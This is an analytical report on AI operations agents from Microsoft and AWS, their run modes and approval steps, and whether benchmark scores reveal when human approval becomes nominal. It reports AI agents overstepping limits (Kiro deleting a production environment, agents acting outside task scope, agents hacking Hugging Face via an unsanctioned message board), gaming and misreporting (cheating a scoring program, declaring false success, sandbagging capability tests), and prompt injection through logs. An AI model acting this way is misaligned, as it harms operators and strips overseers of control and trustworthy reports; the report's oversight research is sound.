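Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to customers of its Azure cloud. The agent investigates alerts and can run commands to fix the problems it finds. Its permissions determine which resources it can reach, and its run mode determines whether it must ask for approval before changing them.

A June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports what it did. Read-only commands run without approval in either mode.

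An agent starts in Review mode by default. Customers can write incident response plans, which specify how the agent should handle a type of alert, but these plans start in Autonomous mode, as do scheduled tasks. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers who write a response plan for production have to change the default to follow that recommendation.

Even in Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to a chat channel or query external data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls.

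Limited permissions may restore a human check that Autonomous mode removes. If an autonomous agent lacks permission for a change, it has to ask a person for temporary access. A cautious customer can therefore leave the mode on Autonomous and grant read-only permissions. Broad permissions give the agent much more power, because Microsoft says it can run any operation available through Azure's command line. Combined with Autonomous mode, they can exceed L4, the highest level in Zhao and colleagues' scale, which covers only reversible actions approved in advance.

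Microsoft advises customers to start with two to four weeks in Review, find the patterns they "consistently approve", and switch those triggers to Autonomous. This is a sensible start, but it measures what engineers approve rather than how the service fares afterward. In Microsoft's own example, the agent proposes restarting a production program that is slow because it is using too much memory, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer might approve that restart every night for a month while a memory leak goes unrepaired. An engineer who approves everything without reading it would also produce a consistent record.

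A few weeks may also supply too few cases. Suppose a trigger fires *n* times and every repair works. If the repairs are independent, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Many alerts don't fire that often in a month, and when one does, the team should probably fix the underlying fault.

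Zhao and colleagues also recommend treating each increase in an agent's authority as reversible. They would return the agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions become more frequent or its telemetry coverage changes. Microsoft's advice covers when to switch a trigger to Autonomous but not when to switch it back.

Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent documentation* claims that the agent reduces routine work and shortens the average time to resolve an incident, but gives no figures.

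### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave its agent authority more slowly than the marketing suggested. In the late 2025 preview, AWS called it an "autonomous on-call engineer", but it could only recommend repairs, and AWS told customers to limit it to read-only permissions. AWS released it generally at the end of March 2026, and in June its tools still couldn't change anything except by opening tickets and support cases.

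AWS listed that restriction first among the agent's safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. For example, an attacker might get a web server to log an instruction for the agent to open the firewall. As long as the agent couldn't change anything, such an instruction could at worst lead to a bad recommendation.

On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes. They are off until a customer enables them. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an engineer's account of trying the feature three days later, quotes AWS's guide on what happens before a command runs:

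1. The customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions, for the agent. It sets the most the agent could ever do. AWS's ready-made role allows nearly everything except managing identities and credentials, which Takayama considered rather broad.
2. The agent proposes a specific change, and an operator approves or rejects it. Every change needs its own approval.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, and only if it is on a list of supported actions that AWS maintains.

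AWS's agent also refuses some operations even when an operator has approved them. It won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage, and AWS tells operators to do that with their own credentials. It also won't alter the permission boundaries that constrain it, or pass a role to another service, since that service could then act with permissions the agent doesn't have.

Takayama tested this on two staged faults. He first deleted a firewall rule so that an application couldn't reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a repair plan, but couldn't carry it out because restoring a firewall rule wasn't a supported action. An operator would therefore have learned little about what the product would do from a benchmark that scored the plan. In the second test, a missing network route had cut off the application. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application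 recovered.

Customers can't switch off the approval step in AWS's agent, according to the guide that Takayama quotes. Azure's agent lets them do so. However, AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the approval as a decision that a customer's software sends back to a paused command. A customer might therefore be able to write a program that sends "approve" every time, though AWS may have ways to prevent this.

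Safety also depends more on the operator's approval than it did in June. If an attacker's instructions shape the agent's investigation, the operator sees a proposal based on them, and her judgment is one of the main remaining defences. The temporary credentials would limit the damage to the one operation she approved.

AWS claims that early customers have cut resolution times by up to 77%, and trade press articles such as *AWS Makes Pair of AI Agents to Automate DevOps Tasks Available* have repeated the figure. It matches one case AWS describes, in which Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. If the figure comes from that case, it rests on one incident and an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agent. The case still shows what the agent is good for. The agent traced the fault to the settings of one function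 and found internal documentation that the team hadn't known about.

### Two approvals that conflict

An operator who approves changes one at a time may not know what other agents are about to do. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A has to delete the machine permanently, while Agent B has to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one.

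If B deletes the machine first, A's attempt fails. B then creates the replacement, which A deletes because it is still retrying. If A deletes the machine first, B finds it gone and creates a new one, undoing A's deletion. Neither agent learns why its command failed.

The example is hypothetical, and AWS's agent would refuse both deletions. But it shows that approval can fail even when everyone reads carefully, because two engineers could each check one of these requests, find it reasonable and approve it. Li and colleagues propose software that keeps a shared record of what every agent is doing and holds back conflicting commands before they reach the cloud provider. Human teams have the same problem, which is why Google lets only one group change the system during an incident.

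### The Kiro outage at Amazon

The best-known outage linked to an AI agent's changes happened at AWS in December 2025 and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported it in early 2026, citing Amazon employees. According to The Decoder's account of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use to manage their AWS costs. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

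Amazon accepts that there was an interruption and that an engineer was using Kiro, but in its published statement it blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as very limited and says that no customers contacted it about the interruption and that none of its computing, storage, database or AI services were affected. A spokesperson told The Stack (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*) that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

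The two accounts are mostly compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is right that correct permissions would have prevented the outage, whether a person or an agent was using the role. But the agent's judgment still matters, because operators limit permissions in case someone uses them badly. Agents in Incident-Arena also changed things outside their task when their access allowed it.

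The public accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask for authorisation. Approval would mean that a human check was in place and failed, whereas the configuration would mean that someone had removed the check beforehand. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

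The employee also said that at least two such outages had occurred, and that they were small but entirely foreseeable. The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that the other incident didn't affect any AWS service that customers use, which might explain some of the disagreement.

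Afterwards Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. According to The Decoder, such review had not been mandatory for the AI tools, which had the same permissions as a human operator. The new rule strengthens the step at which people grant credentials, but depending on how Amazon applies it, the reviewer may never see the commands that an agent runs once it has access.

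Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did. Such a target gives engineers a reason to hand Kiro tasks they would otherwise have done themselves, though nobody has shown that it contributed to this outage.

Two months before the Kiro incident, a larger AWS outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its ordinary automation software. Automation without a language model can do at least as much damage as an AI agent when nobody reviews its actions beforehand.

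### What practitioners report

First-hand accounts from reliability engineers at AI developers would be especially useful, because these engineers run the clusters that AI systems depend on and have early access to the strongest models. Such accounts are hard to find. The closest is Anthropic's disclosure about using Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software. The disclosure describes a risk but not how often the model's fixes were wrong.

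In most of the accounts from elsewhere, agents help with searching. The university's agent found a setting and a forgotten document, and Takayama's agent produced a repair plan for both of the faults he used. These are favourable examples, since AWS selected the first and Takayama took his faults from a demonstration AWS published.

*A Self-Defining Operator*, from researchers at the University of Washington, is more critical. It argues that today's agents are not autonomous, because somebody has to start them or set up the alerts that start them. It compares each agent to an on-call engineer hired for a single incident, who has to work out from scratch what colleagues already know. The paper's own system saves what it learns, which cut recovery time by 52% on repeated faults in 11 open-source applications. That result comes from a version of SREGym, so it is weak evidence of how the system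 would perform on a company's live service.

Part of the criticism is already out of date. By mid-September 2026, AWS had documented event triggers, which start a customer's agent when an alert arrives, and a memory that stores lessons from failed investigations. But those lessons come from corrections that engineers submit, so the memory stores no lesson when an engineer accepts a wrong diagnosis because the service recovered.

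### Has authority followed the scores?

The table lists the main changes in agents' authority alongside public benchmark scores for models available at about the same time. Researchers published some of the scores months later.

| Date | What the product could do | Scores of the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Azure's agent needed approval for any action on a user's behalf | 11.4% of repairs on ITBench (GPT-4o) |
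| October 2025 | Azure's agent could resolve incidents on its own by following runbooks | 12.9% of diagnoses on OpenRCA (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| March 2026 | AWS released its agent, which could only read | 34.9% of diagnoses on OpenRCA (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | Azure's incident response plans ran without approval by default | 75.6% of repairs on SREGym (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
| August 2026 | AWS's agent could make changes, each with approval | 77.8% of attempts perfect on InfraBench (Claude Fable 5) |

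The dates for Azure are approximate. The earliest version of its documentation in this comparison already listed three run modes, one of them probably autonomous, although Microsoft also said there that any action on a user's behalf needed approval. The June default may also have been introduced earlier.

Still, Microsoft was advertising unsupervised repairs by October 2025, when public scores were low. Sonnet 4.5 did repair 10 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, but it identified the root cause in only two. High public scores therefore can't have been Microsoft's reason, though it built AIOpsLab and may have had better results from private tests. Microsoft also said the agent follows a team's runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems. Following a runbook is easier than working out a repair without one, so low scores on open-ended tasks don't show that the product was unsafe.

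AWS's record fits the scores a little better. Its agent gained the ability to make changes only after the scores had risen, and AWS had been preparing for this since at least June, when it created the permissions policy, according to AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). But both companies could see the same public benchmarks, so something other than the scores must explain why, in June 2026, one let its agent repair incidents without asking and the other didn't let its agent repair anything.

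Both vendors advertise speed, and speed gives customers a reason to remove approvals. If an agent finds the fault in four minutes and the engineer takes fifteen to wake up and read the proposal, most of the outage is spent waiting for her. That delay would make an autonomous mode appealing to customers, but it was just as long in 2025 as in 2026, so it doesn't explain the timing.

The evidence on cost mostly concerns adoption. AWS (2026) gives customers with paid support plans monthly credits worth 30% to 100% of their previous month's support spending, which it says greatly reduces or removes the agent's cost for many of them. A customer who pays almost nothing for an agent has little reason to demand proof that it works before trying it. Microsoft began charging for its agent on 1 September 2025, a month before it advertised autonomous repairs. A vendor that charges for an agent's work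 benefits when customers give the agent more to do, but the timing is not evidence that charging led Microsoft to advertise autonomous repairs.

Demand is even harder to judge. Li and colleagues note that Google also offers a cloud agent, so the three largest providers may all feel pressure to keep up with one another. The clearest evidence of pressure to adopt is Amazon's 80% target, but management set that target, and it was for a coding tool.

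This evidence is not enough to choose between speed, cost and demand. Neither vendor seems to have published how many customers use an autonomous mode, what share of proposals engineers refuse, or how often an approved repair makes an incident worse. The refusal rate would be especially useful if reported alongside the time engineers spent reading each proposal, because Zhao and colleagues treat very short reviews as a sign that people are accepting an agent's conclusions without checking them. A vendor whose product displays the Approve button could measure how long engineers take to press it.

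## Whether scores can show that a human chokepoint has become nominal

Benchmark scores are public, but refusal rates and reading times from the vendors are not available. The scores could substitute for them only if an agent's score were also evidence about the engineer who approves its work.

### Six tests without an approver

The main benchmarks differ in most of the ways that would matter to her:

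| Test | What the agent knows at the start | What it may change | Limit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | The type of task, and usually that something is broken | The application, through listed commands | Ten steps in the sample code | A matching answer or a working application |
| ITBench-AA | The alerts from a recorded outage | Nothing | 100 turns | A complete list of causes |
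| SREGym | That something is broken | The cluster | 30 minutes | A diagnosis that passes a checklist, and a healthy system |
| SRE-Marathon | Only the alerts, as they arrive | The cluster, through eight tools | About 90 minutes | Alerts grouped, cause named, fault repaired |
| Incident-Arena | As little as possible | Only what the task allows | One hour | A repair that survives a restart and stays within scope |
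| InfraBench | The job, but not the grading criteria | Everything, as administrator | Usually 30 minutes | Every check passed, including cleanup |

The best results are 56.2% on ITBench-AA, 64.3% on Incident-Arena and 77.8% on InfraBench, while no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. These scores can't be compared directly. SRE-Marathon used cheap models, but it also allowed faults to accumulate and gave the agent no alert when one began.

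None of the six tests includes a person who has to approve anything. This was a reasonable choice because the researchers wanted to measure agents, but any conclusion about the approver requires further argument.

### Four steps from a score to a loss of control

Someone who treats a rising score as a warning about human control is relying on something like this:

1. Agents become able to do the work.
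2. Operators give them the authority to do it.
3. The people at the approval step stop being able to judge the work or take it over.
4. The system acts against those people's wishes, and they can't stop it.

A human chokepoint becomes nominal once people can no longer judge the agent's actions or take over its work, even if the agent never does anything they would object to.

The scores are direct evidence about ability, but they can be too low or too high. Changes to the harness, the software around the model, more than doubled some models' scores on ITBench-AA, so a low score may reflect a good model in a poor harness. A high score may reflect a weak checker or tasks that the model saw in training.

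They are poor evidence about authority, since Microsoft and AWS could see the same public scores and still gave their agents very different powers.

The benchmarks give only indirect evidence about whether people can still judge an agent's work. In SREGym, between a sixth and a third of working repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, so an approver who relies on the agent's explanation has a hard job. That figure doesn't measure how well approvers do the job. If two companies ran the same agent, with the same score, one company's approver could catch most of its mistakes and the other's could catch none.

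The scores give almost no evidence about whether a system would act against people's wishes. Even the forbidden changes in Incident-Arena look more like poor judgment than defiance.

The international safety report by Bengio and colleagues sets out three conditions for loss of control, which cover ability, defiance and authority. None of them covers a decline in the approver's judgment, because the chapter deals with active loss of control and leaves the passive kind partly to a chapter on human autonomy. Someone who followed this framework carefully could therefore still miss a human chokepoint that has become nominal.

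### Capability as an early warning

The best argument for still watching the scores is that an operator can give an agent a credential in a minute but can't give it a skill. If agents can't keep a cluster running, AI systems depend on the people who can, even if those people are careless with permissions. A low score would then give some assurance even where permissions are badly managed.

Bengio and colleagues make this argument in general terms. They list seven capabilities that could help a system escape control, including deception, evading oversight and replicating autonomously, but not running infrastructure. The closest is "agentic capabilities", which means carrying out plans with many tools despite obstacles. Their chapter doesn't discuss operations benchmarks, so applying it to SREGym or InfraBench is this report's own inference.

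*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also favours tracking precursor capabilities, such as replication and resistance to shutdown. It treats the results as evidence about components, not that current systems could cause a full loss of control. An operations score would measure one more component, and nobody knows how high it would have to be to show that a human chokepoint has become nominal. Bengio and colleagues say that such thresholds are hard to set, and that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand.

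*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds the existing evidence weak and attributes this to immature testing rather than low risk. It asks researchers to avoid test material that models have already seen, imitate real deployment and define precisely what they measure. The newer operations benchmarks are fairly realistic, but models may have already seen some of the material, since InfraBench's developers have publicly posted five of their 12 tasks, including the checks. The benchmarks define a repair precisely, but they don't define or measure control.

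Using high SREGym scores to trigger safeguards might also make low scores less reassuring. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. At present, a high SREGym score has no consequences for the model.

### Losing influence by not being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. We tend to underestimate the second reason, the paper argues, because we have never seen a society that could do without human work. Even a dictator, for example, needs soldiers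 and officials, who can refuse orders.

If AI systems do the work, people are no longer needed. They then have less to bargain with, which makes it harder for them to deliberately steer what happens. Politicians might still pass the laws but ask AI systems what to propose, how to write it and what the existing law means. This can happen without any AI system having bad goals, because companies and governments that keep people closely involved fall behind those that don't.

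Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies and don't discuss operations benchmarks. This reference again extends their argument to infrastructure, where it concerns the engineer's bargaining power. While restarting the service requires her, her refusal stops the restart and her manager has to hear her reasons. Once an agent can do the restart and needs only a click, the manager can ask somebody else to click, so her refusal no longer achieves much.

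The four steps could also happen in a different order. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", where firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task. A company that expects agents to handle on-call work in 2028 might stop training engineers for it in 2026. Its approvers would then lose the ability to judge repairs before any agent was good at making them. An impressive benchmark result could speed this up just by raising expectations.

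*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside the slow loss of human influence. That is a large assumption in a forecast about civilisation, but it matters less for an operations team, which could lose its skill through lack of practice even if AI progress stopped today.

The harder problem is measuring whether human approval has become nominal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Where a person must approve each action, every decision is formally theirs, so this fraction could stay at zero even if the agent in practice decided everything. They list as an open research question how to tell helpful assistance from a harmful displacement of human influence, and the same question arises on a smaller scale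 in on-call work.

### Limits outside the system

In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes. Benefits and harms arrive when somebody deploys the system, which gives companies, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them (giving them the right goals), and that controlling them doesn't look especially hard.

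AWS's agent illustrates their case well, although the case isn't about operations benchmarks. The limits on the agent's credentials and on what it can delete would restrict a far better model just as much, so even an operator who understood nothing and approved everything could do only limited damage. On this view, approval without understanding may be tolerable as long as whoever sets the permissions knows what they are doing.

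Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for real-world impact, and they plan to develop their own agent leaderboard into an early-warning system. So they could agree with Bengio and colleagues that operations scores are worth collecting.

They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether companies will keep the outside limits in place when competitors are dropping them. The record so far is mixed. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage, while Microsoft's incident response plans start in Autonomous mode. A limit also stops being outside the system if an agent writes it, and ITBench tests agents on writing security rules.

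They extend their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), which favours resilience over measures such as restricting what companies may release. For a cluster, resilience would presumably include engineers who can run it when the agents fail or somebody has to turn them off. Permissions alone can't preserve the skill those engineers would need.

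### Ten incidents in a row

A common way to play down today's scores is to multiply them. If an agent has an independent chance *p* of resolving each incident, it resolves *n* in a row with probability pⁿ. For ten incidents:

| Chance of success per incident | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra on Incident-Arena) | 1.2% |
| 77.8% (Claude Fable 5 on InfraBench) | 8.1% |
| 93.4% (human administrators on DBA-Bench) | 51% |
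| 99.9% | 99% |

Agents would need a 99.9% success rate to get through ten incidents with 99% confidence, but falling short of that doesn't necessarily show that they are nowhere near running infrastructure alone. The human administrators fail the same test about half the time, and companies still trust them with databases because a failed repair is rarely final. Somebody notices and tries again or calls a colleague.

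An agent can try again too. If its attempts were independent and every failure came to light, an agent with a 64.3% success rate would resolve an incident within three attempts 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.643)³ = 0.95

Both conditions are doubtful. Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and a failed repair can leave the system worse off. In Incident-Arena, agents often declared success while the service was still unhealthy. A retry helps only if something other than the agent detects the failure.

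Multiplying is also valid only if incidents are unrelated. Suppose an agent always fixes 64.3% of the types of fault and never fixes the rest. If a company has ten incidents, each of a randomly chosen type, the agent has a 1.2% chance of fixing all of them. If all ten are of the same type, the chance is 64.3%, and real companies are somewhere in between.

Canale (2026) warns against this kind of multiplication in *The Last Human Gate*, and his data can be used to test it. He tested three models on chains of five or six reviews. Multiplying their success rates for single reviews predicts that they would complete about 75%, 36% and 19% of the chains without a mistake. They completed 77%, 42% and 25%, so the predictions were too low each time, but only by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

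Even when the arithmetic is right, it answers a different question. It estimates when people could leave, whereas an approver may lose her skill much earlier. Suppose a team of eight engineers has 400 incidents a year and an agent takes all it can resolve:

| Agent's success rate | Incidents left for people | Per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3% | 143 | 18 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 0.05 |

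At a 95% success rate, the agent still fails 20 times a year, so the company needs its engineers, but each handles an incident only every five months or so. Google worries about engineers who are on call less than once or twice a quarter. The most dangerous range of scores may therefore be the one where agents handle so many incidents that engineers get too little practice, but still fail often enough that the company needs those engineers.

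The remaining incidents would also be harder than average. Canale calculates that if a fraction *q* of cases goes to people, and those cases used to take *k* times as long as the average case, they made up *qk* of the original work. If a fifth of cases go to people and used to take twice as long as average, people keep 40% of the work. If those cases then take 50% longer than before, perhaps because nobody remembers the system, people's workload is 60% of the original total. Engineers would get more practice than the number of incidents suggests, but they would lose the easier incidents that used to prepare them for the hardest ones.

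### Errors in both directions

The clearest warning so far came when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug evaluation software under time pressure. The model scored 34.9% on OpenRCA, so an alarm set to go off at, say, 80% on an operations benchmark like that one would have missed it. People will start accepting changes they don't fully understand if they face a deadline and the agent is right often enough, even if it isn't reliable.

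A high score could also be a false alarm. For example, a bank's engineers would still be in control alongside an agent that repairs 95% of faults if they handled every incident by hand one week in four, saw the raw telemetry beside each proposal, and regularly turned proposals down.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. They acted without authorisation, but the incident had little to do with approvals. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes agents coordinating the hack on a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) took part between 7 and 13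 July, and that they were trying to get a scoring program to accept cheats.

Operations scores at the time were middling. The best agent in SREGym both diagnosed and repaired about 61% of problems, and ITBench-AA had launched in May with a top score of 47%. The agents didn't ask for permission, so no operator had given them authority over Hugging Face and no engineer had approved the attack. They reached the last of the four steps without going through the second and third.

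A better operations benchmark probably wouldn't have helped. Tests of cyberattack skill, such as UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, were more relevant. The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because sandboxes are the kind of outside limit they rely on. They could fairly answer that these sandboxes were badly built and that OpenAI regained control of its agents.

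### When the reviewer is an agent too

A company can also put an agent at the chokepoint. Canale tested this on the reviews that organisations do before they buy software, connect systems or release an application. Each of his 300 invented projects goes through five or six reviews, such as those for security, contracts and readiness for operation. The agent reads the project's file and returns one of five decisions, and refusing a bad project counts as a success. It also gives its findings, the actions it requires and quotations from the evidence.

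| Model | Right decision | Whole review correct | All of a project's reviews correct | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95.0% | 76.9% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 83.3% | 42.3% | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 74.2% | 24.7% | 1 |

These cheap models almost never approved something they should have stopped in about 1,700 reviews each. All of Gemini's failures and most of the other failures came from not quoting the evidence exactly as required. In the more serious of the two wrongful approvals, Luna passed a contract that lacked a required data-processing agreement.

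Canale helped the models considerably by giving them the rules and facts in machine-readable form, and a simple program that applied those rules got all 1,700 reviews right. He didn't test human reviewers, so the scores don't show that agents review better than people, but they do make it plausible that companies will try using agents as reviewers.

In one of the invented projects, a supplier portal, Gemini found that the operating procedures were still a draft. It let the project go ahead on condition that somebody approve them before launch. The rules allowed this, but a person might otherwise have made that decision about live infrastructure. Gemini asked for conditional approvals 864 times in all. The software that enforces reviewers' authority, which is separate from the model, rejected 466 of those requests.

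A human chokepoint becomes nominal when a company keeps a person to sign what an agent decided, rather than openly abolishing the chokepoint by replacing the reviewer with the agent. Canale's accounting could count this arrangement as progress, because he asks how many hours of human work a review takes, and a ten-second signature takes almost none. He also requires that quality not fall, but the decisions might remain good even if the person signing them adds nothing.

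He includes a short proof that applies to human approvers as well. Let I(x) be everything the reviewer is allowed to see about case *x*, and V(x) the set of acceptable decisions. If

I(x₁) = I(x₂) and V(x₁) ∩ V(x₂) = ∅,

then the two cases look the same but have no acceptable decision in common, so no reviewer can be sure of getting both right. Canale built such a pair. The text of the project's 26 Word documents is identical in both versions, but a separate data file gives a different result for the background check on the supplier. One version deserves approval and the other has to go back for more work.

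An engineer who sees only an agent's summary is in the same position. "Restart the database to clear blocked connections" might describe a safe repair or one that loses an hour of orders, depending on a setting that the summary leaves out, so even a skilled engineer can't tell which she is approving. Her approval was nominal from the first day, but no score would reveal that, and someone would have to look at what the approval screen shows to find out.

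### Testing the people

A company that wants to know whether its approvers can still judge, refuse and take over can test them directly. The simplest place to start is the refusal rate, which the approval software could record. On its own, a low rate proves little, because a good agent gives people few reasons to refuse. It becomes useful next to an estimate of how many proposals were bad. If engineers refuse a share *r* of proposals and a share *e* are bad, the share of bad proposals they catch can't be higher than

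r / e

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad, and the engineers refuse 20. They catch at most 40% of the bad ones. Finding all 50 is difficult because somebody has to investigate proposals that nobody questioned at the time.

The company can avoid that difficulty by slipping proposals it knows to be harmful into the queue, recording whether the engineer approves them, and intercepting them before they run. Many companies already test their staff this way with fake phishing emails. The planted proposals should resemble real agent mistakes, such as the wrong repair for a correctly diagnosed fault, or a fix for a real but irrelevant fault like the low memory limit that misled STRATUS. The test also has to score the engineer's decisions on sound proposals, or an engineer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It needs many planted proposals, because an engineer who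 catches 20 out of 20 could still have a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Research in other fields gives some idea of what such tests might find. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Conditions for on-call engineers are at least as bad, because approving a repair usually takes one click, while refusing it means investigating the outage themselves. Bengio and colleagues also report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The weeks in Review mode that Microsoft suggests may therefore teach engineers to trust the agent while the company is using their approvals to decide how far to trust it. Those weeks would be a good time to test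 engineers with deliberately bad proposals.

Researchers already have records of thousands of agent runs from SREGym and Incident-Arena, and the benchmarks' checkers have established which repairs worked. They could show these runs to engineers, ask them to approve or refuse each repair, and measure how often the engineers are right. They could then test whether raw telemetry, a list of the agent's commands or a second explanation improves the engineers' judgment. DiagDBench has something like this for a single case, the human administrator's review of GPT-6 Astra's database repair.

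A company can learn whether people can take over only by switching the agents off. It could inject a fault into a test copy of its service, give the engineers their ordinary tools, and measure how long they take to find the cause and restore the service. Some of these drills should begin halfway through an agent's repair, because in a real emergency the engineers would inherit a partly changed system. Drills somewhat overstate how well engineers would perform, because everyone is awake and expecting trouble, so a team that fails one would probably do worse in an unexpected outage at night.

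The closest evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using it. They caution that this research is young, and detecting tumours is a different skill from tracing a retry storm. The study could detect the decline because it had a measurement from before the clinicians used AI. A company about to introduce an agent can get a similar baseline from a week of drills. After a year with agents, it is too late to measure that baseline, and the company can at best compare its engineers with those on teams that still work without agents.
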